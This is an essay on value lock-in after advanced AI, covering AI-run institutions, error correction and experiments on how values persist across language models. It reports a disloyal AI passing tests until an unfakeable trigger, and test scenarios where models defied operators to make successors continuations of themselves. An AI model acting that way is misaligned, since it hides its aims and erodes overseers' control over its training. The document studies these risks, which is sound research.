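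The nightwatchman has to travel with the colonists because punishment from another galaxy would arrive millions of years too late. With enough colonies, even rare disasters become likely. If each of a billion independent star systems had a one-in-a-billion chance of going badly wrong, the chance of at least one doing so would be 63%. The nightwatchman would prevent new probes from leaving without a copy of itself. It could also enforce contracts between distant owners, which would make trade much easier.

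Forethought acknowledges that this would be a lock-in event. A code too broad or too hard to update could prevent moral progress everywhere, while one too easy to change might let somebody remove its protections. The AI would have to watch large factories and computers, and a flaw shared by every copy would endanger every colony. Forethought would probably oppose the plan without very strong guarantees that the AI would enforce only a narrow code. It suggests that the guards might switch themselves off once cosmic expansion had carried galaxies too far apart to affect one another, although this would leave nobody to prevent suffering within them.

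### Lasting owners and lasting values

An allocation of property directly preserves only who has power. Henry Ford and his son Edsel endowed the Ford Foundation with a fortune made in business. The money lasted, but the foundation moved away from the family's values. In 1977 Henry Ford II left its board, complaining that the foundation showed little appreciation of the capitalism that had paid for it.

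The same could happen to the owners of stars. Suppose a dynasty that cares about digital minds receives a galaxy that would otherwise have gone to an indifferent one. If either dynasty can change its mind, the difference between them will fade, as it did between the two societies in the earlier model, no matter how secure their borders are. The allocation would have a lasting influence on values only if owners lived indefinitely or found a way to make their successors agree with them.

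The number of independent owners could matter even if their values keep changing. Suppose each owner has a 5% chance of reaching some unusual but important moral insight. A single owner has a 95% chance of missing it, while at least one of a thousand owners who think independently will almost certainly reach it. The expected share of resources held by people with the insight is 5% in both cases, but with a thousand owners, those people can trade with the others and may achieve far more than their own share would allow. Having a thousand owners also makes it much more likely that at least one is cruel, and secure borders would protect that owner too.

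## Could AI-run institutions preserve values for very long periods?

Henry Ford couldn't make the later directors of his foundation agree with him. But according to *AGI and Lock-in*, AGI would make it technically possible, with enough investment, to build institutions that faithfully pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. Such an institution would have to store a detailed record of its values, be run by AIs that act on them, detect when those AIs begin to change, and prevent anyone from overthrowing it.

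### Storing a record of the values

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that founders could store a whole mind instead of a text. This might be an emulation of a human brain, or an AI that had spent a long time questioning the founders about borderline cases. Later generations could start it up and ask it what to do, whereas readers of the Bible cannot ask its writers about new technologies.

The stored mind would be a very large computer file, and computers occasionally corrupt files. The simplest form of error correction is to keep several copies and go by the majority. Suppose a computer stores a single binary digit, a 0 or a 1, in three places. Each copy has a one-in-a-thousand chance of flipping before the next daily repair, when the computer resets any odd one out to match the others. The majority is wrong only if at least two copies flip on the same day, which has probability

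3 × 0.001² × 0.999 + 0.001³ ≈ 0.000003,

or about three in a million. Adding more copies makes errors much rarer still.

| Copies | Chance of losing the majority in a day | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 2.7 years |
| 3 | 3 in a million | 900 years |
| 5 | 1 in 100 million | 270,000 years |
| 7 | 3.5 in 100 billion | 78 million years |
| 9 | 1.3 in 10 trillion | 22 billion years |

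Real computer memory is far more reliable than this. In the online discussion of *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden calculated that five copies of every digit, with daily repairs, would have a 99.99% chance of keeping a petabyte (a million gigabytes) free of errors for a billion years. Storing all five copies at each of five sites, in case of earthquakes and other accidents, brings the total to 25 copies.

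These figures depend on the copies failing independently. If a flaw in the repair software had a one-in-a-million chance each day of corrupting every copy at once, the values would last at most about 2,700 years on average, and adding copies wouldn't raise that limit.

A perfectly preserved record can still be ambiguous. Suppose an institution preserves the sentence "no animal may live in a cage" exactly, and thousands of years later somebody creates digital hens that live in a simulated barn with no door. Error correction can't settle whether the hens are animals or whether the barn is a cage. A stored mind could answer, but it would first have to learn what a digital hen is, and how it learned this might affect its opinion.

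### Building AIs that keep the values

The next step assumes that people have learned to align AGI with intended goals, which nobody can yet do reliably. Finnveden and colleagues argue that preserving values requires solving only an easier version of this problem, because the AIs needn't be more capable than humans. If the institution has no rivals, the AIs needn't be cheap or fast either, and their designers could test each one for as long as they liked. Finnveden and colleagues think that if people build AGI without solving alignment, misaligned AIs will probably end up in control.

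An aligned AI may not stay aligned, because it has to keep learning about the world. If engineers could put its goals in a separate file that learning did not change, error correction would be enough to protect them. But human values seem to consist of many habits, intuitions and patterns of thought, all of which can change with experience, and AGI may be similar. Experiments on current models can test this only over short periods.

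The proposed safeguard is for the institution to consult the original stored mind before making an important decision. It would start several fresh copies of that mind, explain the situation to each in a different way, and let them discuss it. In Forethought's essay on persistent path dependence, MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

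The fresh copies would also check on AIs that had worked for a long time. If a fresh copy hears a fair summary of an AI's plans and is confident that they break a rule it never wanted broken, the AI has probably drifted. Another warning sign is a verdict that depends on the order in which the AI heard the arguments. AIs that did routine work could return to a well-tested state as often as the job allowed.

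A disloyal AI could pass tests by behaving well until it saw something its testers couldn't fake, such as the published factors of an enormous number that nobody had been able to factor. Finnveden and colleagues suggest putting AIs under close supervision whenever such an event occurs, or reading their internal computations to discover their aims. They think the second method would more likely than not be possible for an institution willing to pay for it.

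### When every copy makes the same mistake

Voting among restored minds, like voting among copies of a digit, protects poorly against errors that the voters share. Suppose each mind has a 10% chance of reaching the wrong verdict. If their mistakes are independent, a majority of eleven will be wrong only about three times in 10,000. If they all share the flaw that causes the mistake, the majority will be wrong 10% of the time, however many vote.

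Wei Dai raised a problem of this kind in the discussion of *AGI and Lock-in*. A civilisation might, for example, have the fixed goal of creating as much pleasure as possible. One of its AIs could find what looks like a convincing argument for a new kind of mind that produces twice as much pleasure from the same resources. If the argument is wrong but exploits a flaw in reasoning that every AI in the civilisation shares, they could all approve the new design, and the civilisation would from then on produce something other than what its founders wanted.

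Finnveden agreed that this was an open question for any civilisation that keeps thinking about its values. His best guess was that a competent civilisation would eventually get such things right, because it would have plenty of time and could repeat its reasoning under many conditions. A civilisation that cared only about avoiding change could give its AIs narrow jobs and forbid anything that looked like philosophy, though he added that doing so seemed a bad idea.

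Dai doubted that a civilisation could ban philosophy without also giving up much of its technology, since new inventions raise philosophical questions about how to use them safely. Dai also thought the paper should have addressed how much value would be lost in achieving stability. If the only reliable way to preserve a set of values loses 99% of what the universe could have been worth, that loss matters more than whether the values can be preserved.

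The end of philosophy is a good reason for thoughtful people not to build such an institution, but it might not deter a fanatic, who may not regard it as a loss. Finnveden and colleagues also concede that institutions that keep investigating moral questions might all arrive at similar values. If so, a founder's particular values would last only in institutions that did not examine them.

### Keeping outsiders from interfering

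The strongest form of the argument assumes that one institution already has uncontested military and economic power. Natural disasters would then be a fairly small problem. Toby Ord estimates that the chance that they cause human extinction or permanent collapse is about 1 in 10,000 per century. If that risk never changed, humanity would have a 37% chance of surviving it for a million years. AIs should do better, because they don't catch diseases and could run on nuclear power if dust from an asteroid impact blocked the Sun.

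To prevent rebellion, the institution could assign a loyal AI to watch each inhabitant. In 2022, renting chips with roughly the processing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour. Watching eight billion people around the clock at that price would cost $700 trillion a year, several times the world's annual output. If computing became a hundred times cheaper, the cost would fall to $7 trillion a year, and an economy with AGI could be much larger than today's. Finnveden and colleagues think far less surveillance would probably be enough, as long as it stopped people from building weapons of mass destruction, founding a rival power or escaping into space.

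They consider their arguments about storage and outside threats solid, but are less sure about alignment and drift because they can't show that they have found every source of drift. They are most confident about a civilisation that stays on Earth for millions of years, since it could stop changing. Stability for trillions of years would require space travel, and an encounter with aliens might end it. Leaving aliens aside, they still think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for that long. They are judging only what is feasible, and accept that almost nobody may want an institution whose goals can never be changed.

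### Removing the old causes of change

MacAskill describes several other technologies that could make values last, some of which would work without a single dominant power. Each would weaken something that has made values change in the past.

If rulers were immortal, death would no longer force them to hand over power. If Stalin could have uploaded his mind to a computer in the 1950s, copies of him could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army. Without outside interference, the regime might have lasted indefinitely. North Korea's rulers have tried to preserve one ideology through two successions, but Formation Research, a group that studies lock-in, notes that each new leader differed from the last in personality, health and competence.

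But ageing may matter less than these examples suggest. Finnveden and colleagues mention an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which ending ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only four more years, presumably because so many lose power in other ways. Immortal rulers could also change their minds. The economist Robin Hanson (2022), in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, points out that firms, cities and nations can already last more or less forever, yet their values often change greatly.

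Values also change because children disagree with their parents. But MacAskill expects most future minds to be AIs, whose makers will choose their preferences, and parents may eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. A dictator could then design his subjects to love him and wouldn't need to spy on them. A free society might entrench its respectable opinions in a similar way.

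Adults also change their minds, for example by losing their faith or switching parties. With a good enough understanding of the brain, or of the code that runs a digital mind, believers could make themselves permanently certain of their religion. MacAskill worries that people who aren't fanatics would do this too, because they might be pressured to prove their loyalty by making it irreversible.

New technology has also changed values. Farming probably made people more accepting of hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. This source of change would disappear at technological maturity, when people or AIs have invented every major technology. Until then, AI could make invention much faster, so values might have to survive a very turbulent period before they became stable. A ruler who used each new technology to stay in power until the next arrived might reach MacAskill's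 lock-in escape velocity.

### Competition between value systems

None of these technologies would necessarily stop a rival from conquering the society that used them. Karnofsky thinks advanced technology could remove most sources of change but is not particularly likely to end military competition. He calls lock-in one of the two weakest points in his case that this may be the most important century, and admits that his treatment of it is thin. He says most of the practical importance of his case would remain without it.

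Karnofsky describes three possible futures. Governments might make permanent whatever features of society they like. The future might instead stay open, perhaps because people deliberately protect its openness. Or constant competition might fill the galaxy with the hardest-working and most aggressive beings, which would make the outcome predictable even though nobody chose it.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) examines this last possibility in *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*. One reason for optimism is that good people can copy their rivals' strategies. If one group wants happy people and another wants paperclips, both can gather resources and weapons in the same way, and need only differ in what they finally make.

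Carlsmith thinks this may fail against what he calls locusts, beings that want only to grow and consume as fast as possible. On reaching a galaxy, locusts might burn all of it to travel 1% faster to the next, which makes no sense for anyone who wanted to use the galaxy. If locusts and their rivals started out equal, and this gave the locusts 1% more growth at each of 1,000 stages, they would end up with about 21,000 times as much. No one could make a deal with them to slow down, because they want to burn resources.

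Other, more familiar disadvantages come from refusing to lie or steal, or from spending resources on protecting the weak. Preserving values also takes resources, which rivals can save if they don't mind their values changing. Philip Trammell, who co-wrote *Capital in the 22nd Century*, asked Finnveden whether a civilisation that used 24/25 of its storage for backups could compete with one that didn't.

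Finnveden replied that only a few crucial files would need so many copies, such as the minds of the main decision-makers. He added that random errors might do the most damage by splitting a civilisation into factions that a united enemy could conquer, so everyone would have a reason to prevent them. That seems a good answer about storage, but an institution would probably lose more by refusing to investigate new ideas, or by using weaker AIs because their goals were easier to check, than by storing extra copies.

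A competitive future could still have some value. Beren Millidge argues in *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* that human values came out of evolutionary competition, and Carlsmith allows that beings clever enough to build spaceships might also be conscious. But if competition selects the same values whatever values it starts from, a reformer's influence on the starting values will not last, whether the eventual values are good or bad.

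Secure borders between star systems or a world government might weaken this competitive pressure. Carlsmith thinks the best futures probably require restricting competition, at least from locusts, but he finds the power needed to do that frightening. Hanson guesses that values would converge much sooner under central powers that regulated competition than under competition itself. If he is right, an institution set up to protect a variety of values could reduce that variety.

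### Would anyone try?

Many rulers have tried to eliminate rival values without these tools. Besides the crusade against the Cathars, MacAskill mentions Mary I of England, who burned Protestants at the stake, and Elizabeth I, who a few years later executed Catholics and outlawed their Mass. In the twentieth century, Hitler crushed opposition within his own party, Stalin's Great Terror killed about a million people, and Pol Pot's Khmer Rouge abolished religion in Cambodia.

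Several of these attempts failed for reasons that AGI might remove. Mary died after five years on the throne, and her half-sister Elizabeth reversed her religious policy. Stalin's successor denounced him three years after his death. Foreign armies overthrew Hitler and Pol Pot. These failures are therefore only weak evidence that a similar attempt would fail after AGI.

These examples are also limited evidence of what rulers want. MacAskill selected cases of suppression, so they can't show what share of rulers would attempt it. Wanting to crush a rival faith is different from wanting to make one's own opinions permanent. Elizabeth could have wanted Catholicism gone from England without wanting to bind the Church of England to her views for a million years. Karnofsky observes that most governments today see their job as improving people's lives, not keeping everything as it is.

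Even if few rulers want lock-in, one success could be enough. Suppose once the technology exists, there is a 0.1% chance each year that somebody uses it to fix the world's values. The chance that this has happened reaches 63% after 1,000 years and more than 99.99% after 10,000. This assumes the yearly chance doesn't fall towards zero. As Finnveden and colleagues point out, a society that made lock-in permanently unlikely would already have stabilised at least one of its own features.

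People may also want stability for more ordinary reasons. If AI compresses decades of upheaval into a year, leaders might need far more stable institutions just to stay safe and in office for the rest of their natural lives. Once they had built surveillance systems and loyal AIs, making the arrangement last much longer might take little extra effort.

### Using the same tools for weaker commitments

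An institution could use these tools to prevent a coup and still let people change its laws by voting. MacAskill also imagines a treaty that AIs enforce. Two countries would build all their military and police AIs so that none would help break it, and each would inspect the other's AIs. A treaty that expired after twenty years could prevent a war without binding the next generation.

An AI that guarded only a right of revision would have an easier job than one that enforced a complete set of values. Deciding whether a government held an election on time requires much less philosophical judgment than deciding what makes a life good. Some cases would still be hard, such as how to count billions of digital citizens that someone created to win a vote.

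In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that societies should adapt markets and democracy to the far future instead of inventing radically new institutions. In their view, these systems have succeeded partly because they correct errors and adjust in ways nobody could have planned. For example, people in the nineteenth century could not have foreseen that the twentieth-century counterpart of a coal miner might be an ultrasound technician. An AI guard that preserved every detail of today's elections would prevent this kind of adjustment. It would do better to let people change the voting rules and forbid only changes that would stop them from voting again.

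Formation Research suggests limiting the life of the controlling AI by making it wear out or restart at regular intervals. But restarting could instead help preserve the AI's values, and Finnveden and colleagues recommend resetting AIs for that purpose. An AI that returns to its original state with all its powers will go on as before. A restart weakens its control only if people take over in the meantime and can decide whether to give control back. Formation Research also acknowledges that the plan would fail if the AI could redesign itself.

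Protecting people's right to revise an institution's values wouldn't preserve a reformer's own values, since people who can vote to protect animals can also vote to stop protecting them. But a reformer who secured that right where it would otherwise have been lost could make a lasting difference without knowing which values people would later choose.

The greatest danger is that loyal armies and thorough surveillance can be used to enforce almost any instructions. Anyone who builds them to guarantee elections has also built most of what a dictator would need. As a precaution, several countries could share control of them and all have to approve any change to their instructions, but this would make honest mistakes harder to correct.

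## Experiments on whether AI systems carry values forward

Researchers can test what happens to the values of present language models when developers train them further, use them to train other models, or let people talk to them, but nobody can directly test whether AIs could preserve values for millions of years. In these experiments, a "value" is usually a set of answers to opinion questions, and sometimes a favourite animal. Most of the models are small, available for anyone to download, and far less capable than the best models of late 2026.

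### From one stage of training to the next

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a large collection of text, which is called pre-training. They then turn the model into an assistant through post-training. This usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Preference training then pushes the model towards answers that people or other models have preferred.

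In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed four models through post-training. They repeatedly asked each model 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and used GPT-4o to judge whether the answers were supportive, neutral or opposed. Supervised fine-tuning quickly set the values the models expressed. When a small Llama model trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, its chance of giving a neutral answer about immigration rose by 38 percentage points and was near its peak within the first tenth of training. When the same model trained instead on Alpaca, a set of examples written by another AI, it became more supportive of immigration and hardly more neutral.

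The training data explain most of this. About 72% of the relevant examples in WildChat were neutral, and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. The datasets' creators mainly wanted models to follow instructions, so they included these opinions unintentionally.

Preference training on two popular datasets usually moved these values much less, although one method still raised support on climate change by 27 points. Bhatia and colleagues suspected this was because the preferred and rejected answers in those datasets differ mostly in style, so they created 9,453 pairs of answers that took opposite sides. DPO, a common training method, then strongly amplified the preferred side if the model already favoured it, and otherwise moved the model only part of the way towards it. PPO, another common method, changed almost nothing, probably because it penalises a model for departing from its starting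 point. The early values had survived partly because training on the popular datasets didn't push against them.

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used survey questions that most Democrats and most Republicans answer differently to train 11 copies of a Llama model to agree with Democrats anywhere from 0% to 99% of the time. They then tried to bring each copy back to equal agreement. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly balanced mix of answers worked for all 11. DPO on a balanced mix left the copies close to where they had started, and correcting a strong leaning required a clear majority of opposing answers. With some sequences that included a reinforcement-learning method, some copies could not be rebalanced with any mix.

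A value could also leave traces in a model after training reversed it. Liu and colleagues took models that now leaned Democratic and fine-tuned them on Republican answers. Among models with three stages of training, this flipped 83% of the Democratic answers in those that had originally leaned Republican, but only 28% in those that had always leaned Democratic. The gap was much smaller (37% against 26%) among models with two stages.

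These results suggest that how long values last in present models depends on what the developer does next. A developer who wants to change a model's opinions can usually do it with an ordinary fine-tuning run. That should reassure anyone worried about accidental lock-in, but it also means a reformer can't rely on a value staying in a model after the people in charge stop wanting it there.

### From one model to another

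Developers often replace their models, so a value can last only if it passes to new ones. One way it can pass is through distillation, in which a "student" model learns from the outputs of a "teacher" model. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described a form of distillation they called subliminal learning.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the usual procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue sequences of random numbers. They discard any output that contains anything except numbers, and fine-tune a student model on about 10,000 of the remaining sequences. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often names the cat, although the word never appears in its fine-tuning data.

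Cloud and colleagues found that this largely required the teacher and student to start as the same model. They also proved that if the teacher and student start with identical weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour), a small enough step towards imitating the teacher on any data cannot move the student away from the teacher on the trait the teacher was trained for. The effect is much weaker between different models. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen student named cats in 57–80% of its answers after training on a million number sequences from a Qwen teacher. A Llama student trained on the same sequences named cats in only a few percent of its answers.

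Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested many more combinations, using small models that differed in their starting weights, training data, size or design. They found some transfer in every case. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of training runs gave the student a stronger preference than any comparison run, typically by 35 percentage points. When both the starting weights and the order of the training data differed, only 19% of runs did so, typically by less than one point.

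Transfer can fail for other reasons too. Nief and colleagues trained Qwen students with the standard instruction that precedes every conversation with a Qwen model. One group named the wolf in about 50% of answers with the instruction, but only 13% when the researchers removed it, close to the 9% of an untrained model. The effect also depended on the size of the small add-on they trained, and vanished when they retrained the whole model instead. Tang and colleagues did get transfer from retraining a whole model, but their model was much smaller. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that a trait won't transfer if researchers can't produce it by directly adjusting the model's internal activity.

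A single step from teacher to student is weak evidence of persistence. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) extended the chain to ten generations. They trained a Qwen model to prefer owls, fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on numbers it generated, then used that copy's numbers to train the next, repeating the process through the tenth generation. When asked questions about choosing an animal, the teachers mentioned owls in every answer, while an untreated model never did. The rate was 55.6% among the first students and 21.1% in the tenth generation.

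After the first step, the rate fell by an average of about 10% a generation, and the losses became smaller as the chain went on. Vo and colleagues also measured how far each model's internal activity had shifted in the same direction as the teachers'. The tenth generation kept about 58% of the teachers' shift at one layer, and the results fitted a curve in which the shift shrinks by about 7% each time the number of generations doubles. If that curve continued to generation 1,000, about 35% would remain. If the models instead kept losing 1.5% a generation, the recent average, less than one part in a million would remain. Ten generations are too few to show which is right, and Vo and colleagues say that they can't rule out a permanent floor either.

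These were also favourable conditions. There were only three chains, and the researchers chose two of them because their teachers produced plenty of usable numbers. Every generation started from a copy of the same model. Subliminal learning mostly depends on that shared starting point, which is lost when a company builds a new model from scratch. However, a preference that seems to have disappeared may still be present. Without the standard instruction, the tenth generation never mentioned owls, but the internal shift was still there.

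Opinions may pass between models more easily than a preference for owls does. Liu and colleagues had Llama teacher models with opposite political, religious or educational leanings answer thousands of questions about mathematics, common sense and general knowledge. They then trained smaller models from three families on the answers. Models from all three families picked up some of their teachers' leanings, even though the questions didn't ask for opinions.

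Anthropic's *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) suggests another way for values to pass from one generation to the next. In this account, pre-training teaches a language model to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional heroes and robots. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Each training example is evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is. For example, a model that learns to write insecure code without warning the user may start to express a desire to harm people, because a malicious character would plausibly do both. This doesn't happen if the user in the training examples explicitly asks for insecure code.

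The theory also explains how a model can acquire a trait from a description. Researchers trained a model on statements that an AI assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When they told the model to be Pangolin, it answered in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. If this generalises, books and articles about how AIs behave could influence many later models, even ones that share no weights, for as long as developers keep training on those texts. Marks and colleagues therefore recommend adding good AI role models to the training data. However, they are unsure how complete the theory is, and this evidence doesn't show how long the influence would last as later writers add billions of pages.

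AIs might also pass values on when they help build their successors. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) gave models some control over a successor's training in a set of test scenarios. When a model had a conception of itself that the successor could share, it went against the operator's instructions about half the time and made the successor a continuation of itself. These were only test scenarios, but the result is a reason not to assume that an AI developer's values will be the only ones that pass to the next model.

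### From models to people and back

Models learn from what people write, and people learn from models. If each treats the other as an independent source, an opinion can gain support just by passing back and forth between them. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models this with a group of people all estimating the same unknown number. Each person makes noisy observations and tells an AI what they believe. The AI combines these beliefs and announces the result, and everyone updates on it without realising that it already includes their own opinion.

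Let N be the number of agents including the AI, λ₁ the weight the AI gives to each person's belief, and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the AI's. The outcome depends on whether

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1.

The left-hand side is the number by which borrowed confidence is multiplied each time it goes round the loop. If it is 0.9, the borrowed confidence fades and everyone eventually finds the right answer. If it is 1.1, confidence from a single observation is nearly 14,000 times as large after 100 loops. New evidence accumulates too slowly to offset this growth, so the group becomes certain of a wrong answer that depends heavily on its earliest observations. With 100 people, this happens even if the two weights are only a little above 0.1.

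This would be a permanent effect of early events, but a reformer should hardly want it, since it comes from people losing the ability to learn. The condition is also harder to meet than it looks because, as Qiu and colleagues acknowledge, people tend to give each person's opinion less weight in a larger group. The people in the model also never notice that the AI is repeating them.

Qiu and colleagues then simulated the loop with 100 copies of GPT-4.1 Nano, which played people with opinions from a Reddit debating forum. Another copy played an expert who summarised everyone's views. On all four topics, the simulated people ended up clustered near one extreme. The simulation shows that such a loop can produce uniformity, but not how often it does, because the simulated people were told how much to trust the expert and received no new evidence about the world.

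For evidence about real people, Qiu and colleagues analysed 837,989 WildChat conversations from 167,062 users over a year. The diversity of ideas about morality, politics and religion in users' messages fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. On their main measure, the trend turned downward each of the three times a new version of a model replaced an old one. When they compared each heavy user's messages over time, all six measures pointed towards lower diversity after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant. They call this early-stage evidence. People may have used the new versions for a narrower range of tasks, and what people ask a chatbot is a poor guide to everything they believe.

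### Assistants that hold people to their old values

A model from Google DeepMind concerns personal assistants, each of which learns one user's values. In July 2026 Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, described it with three main variables. V stands for a person's values, M for the assistant's picture of those values, and E for the values that would best suit current conditions. Leaving out other people's influence, they change as follows:

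dV/dt = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

dM/dt = λ(V − M)

The person moves towards the assistant's picture at a rate α, which measures the assistant's influence, and towards what conditions require at a rate w. The assistant updates its picture at a rate λ. If conditions change at a steady speed v, the person ends up behind them by

(v/w) × (1 + α/λ).

Without an assistant, the lag is v/w. An assistant doubles this lag at the default settings, where α and λ are both 0.1, and makes it six times as long if α rises to 0.5. The danger is therefore a persuasive assistant with an out-of-date picture of its user. In simulations with 1,000 people, recovery from a sudden change in conditions became much slower when α was above about 0.25 and λ was below 0.1. The simulated people kept using their assistants throughout, because an assistant that agrees with its user gives no sign that both are out of date.

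Tomašev and colleagues call this value lock-in, but in the basic model it is only a temporary delay. They prove that the effect of any temporary shock decays. Once conditions stop changing, people catch up with them, assistants catch up with people, and the old values no longer have any effect.

The DeepMind model gives a different result if the assistant also filters what its user sees of the world. The user then learns more slowly from direct experience, and the lag grows without limit as the filtering becomes complete. The model is more optimistic than the one by Qiu and colleagues, probably mainly because its people normally keep learning from the world at the same rate, however confident they are.

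The other change is for the developer to give every assistant a fixed set of values. People's values then settle somewhere between the assistants' values and the ones that suit people's conditions. If the two influences are equally strong, they settle halfway. They stay there only as long as the developer keeps giving assistants those fixed values, and would move back if it stopped.

Instead of keeping α fixed, an assistant can use adaptive alignment, reducing its influence when a person's values have fallen far behind conditions and restoring it later. In a simulated shock, a strong fixed assistant held its user near the old values, while an adaptive one let the user's values change. Updating the assistant's picture of the user faster also helped, because otherwise the old picture pulled the user back once the assistant's influence returned.

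The assistant has to know E, so somebody must decide whether people ought to adapt to a given change in society. If a government were taking away people's rights, an adaptive assistant could help its users get used to the loss, while one that held them to their old values might help them resist. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty. Their model also has no births or deaths, so by "long-term" they mean within a generation.

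An earlier project, *ProgressGym* (2024), by Tianyi Alex Qiu and colleagues, used history to try to teach AI to handle changing values. It trained language models on texts from the thirteenth to the twenty-first century and set tasks such as following a change in values as it happened or predicting the next one. This is a sensible way to test whether a method would have locked in the morality of 1700. But the surviving texts come mostly from the small minority who could write, and a method that correctly extends a past trend may still fail when moral change takes a new direction.

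### How long AI persuasion lasts

Researchers can measure how quickly people return to their old views after talking to an AI. Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) in which short conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by 20% on average. The effect had not diminished two months later. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found that the effect faded faster. A month after people discussed a political issue with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the immediate effect on their attitudes remained.

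The difference may come from the topic. A person who learns that a factual claim is false has little reason to start believing it again, while a person with a new opinion on taxes keeps hearing opposing arguments. If the effect of political persuasion kept falling to 40% of its previous strength each month, less than 0.002% would be left after a year. The true figure is probably higher, since effects often fade fastest at first, as they did in the chain of owl-loving models.

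People who use an assistant every day have many conversations with it. Suppose that each month's conversations push someone's opinion by the same amount and 40% of the accumulated effect remains the next month. The total levels off at about 1.7 times a single month's push, and nearly all of it disappears within half a year of the last conversation. As with the developer's fixed values, the effect would last only if someone kept up the pressure. Neither experiment tested whether the people who changed their minds went on to influence other people or the training data of later models.

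### What more generations could show

One advantage of studying persistence in AI rather than in human history is that AI generations are short. Vo and colleagues ran all their chains on a single rented graphics processor. Someone could run a thousand generations, far more than historians could study in a movement like abolitionism, and vary the starting models and randomly mix the teachers to find out whether the losses keep shrinking.

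Such an experiment would measure how well values survive copying, but it would leave out people's decisions about what to copy. A company may keep old values because retraining is expensive or its users dislike change, or drop them because of a lawsuit, a new owner or a better idea. The chance of such decisions over a century is much harder to measure than the loss of values from one model to the next, and probably matters more.

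## Is the arrival of advanced AI an unusually changeable period?

In a plastic period, people can change an outcome fairly easily, but the outcome will be much harder to change later. AI companies can now rewrite the values they give their models in a matter of months. If those values stay that easy to change, this is a bad time for reformers to seek lasting influence, because others can undo their work just as easily.

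Suppose a company has a 50% chance each year of overwriting any given rule for its AI, until a date when the rules become permanent. If that date is ten years away, a rule adopted today has about a 0.1% chance of surviving until then, while a rule adopted with one year left has a 50% chance. A reformer who knew the date would save most of her effort for the end. But if nobody knows the date, and there is a 10% chance each year that the rules become permanent, a rule adopted today has about an 18% chance of lasting. The average wait is still about ten years, but the rules might become permanent much sooner, so a reformer who waits may act too late.

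This arithmetic assumes that an overwritten rule has no effect on later rules. If later authors start from earlier drafts, early work is worth more, as in the Pólya urn.

### Turning points and hindsight

Political scientists call such periods critical junctures. In *The Study of Critical Junctures* (2007), Giovanni Capoccia and Daniel Kelemen define one as a period, short compared with how long its effects last, in which people's choices are much more likely than usual to affect a particular outcome. They suggest judging how critical a juncture was by how much it changed the probability of the outcome and how long its effects lasted relative to the juncture itself. For example, if a three-month negotiation shapes an institution for 75 years, the effects last 300 times as long as the negotiation.

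Scholars often identify junctures by starting with an institution that lasted and tracing it back to its origin. This makes upheavals seem to produce lasting institutions more often than they do, because it leaves out the upheavals that produced none. Capoccia and Kelemen point out that a period can be a juncture even if everything ends up as it was before, as long as people could realistically have chosen something else.

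A period can also be critical for one institution and not for another. In 1848 revolutions spread across much of Europe, and many people expected a new political order. Within about two years the old rulers had regained control in most places. But the revolution permanently abolished the compulsory labour that peasants in the Austrian Empire owed their lords. The arrival of AI could likewise be a turning point for how AIs treat people but have little effect on, say, the US Senate.

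### The most influential time in history?

In a 2019 essay, *Are We Living at the Most Influential Time in History?*, MacAskill argued that we probably aren't. The question matters to longtermists because if later generations will have better opportunities, it may be best to save money and build up knowledge for them.

He argued mainly from base rates. If civilisation lasts a billion years, it will span ten million centuries, so the chance that ours is the most influential is one in ten million before we look at any evidence. We would need extraordinary evidence to overcome such low odds, and he thought the arguments for our century's importance were too speculative to provide it. He also argued that people's ability to improve the long-run future has grown with their knowledge and will probably keep growing.

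Toby Ord replied that it is a mistake to treat all centuries as equally likely. If humanity might go extinct or lock in its future, only people who live before that happens can influence it, so early centuries deserve more weight. One way to model this is Laplace's rule of succession, which gives an event that has not happened in n trials a 1/(n + 2) chance of happening in the next. After about 3,000 centuries of human existence without such an event, its chance of happening in the next century is about one in 3,000, however long the future might be.

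Suppose we then find evidence that is 300 times as likely if this century is decisive. That evidence would raise a starting chance of one in 3,000 to about 9%, but a starting chance of one in ten million to only 0.003%. Most of the disagreement comes from the starting point. Ord's seems better, because once a decisive event has happened, later centuries can't influence it. But Laplace's rule is still a crude guide, since it treats the Stone Age and the age of AI as equivalent trials.

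MacAskill's more recent work is much closer to Ord's position. He expects the variance of the future's value to fall by a third this century, which is an enormous share for one century when even a million-year civilisation would have 10,000 of them. His Forethought staff page, *William MacAskill*, lists 20 articles since August 2025, and nine are about preparing for AGI or shaping how AIs behave. This isn't a complete reversal, because in 2019 he allowed that the present might be extremely influential without being the most influential time of all. The case for trying to improve future values now requires only that the present be extremely influential.

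### Is it better to act as if AGI will come soon?

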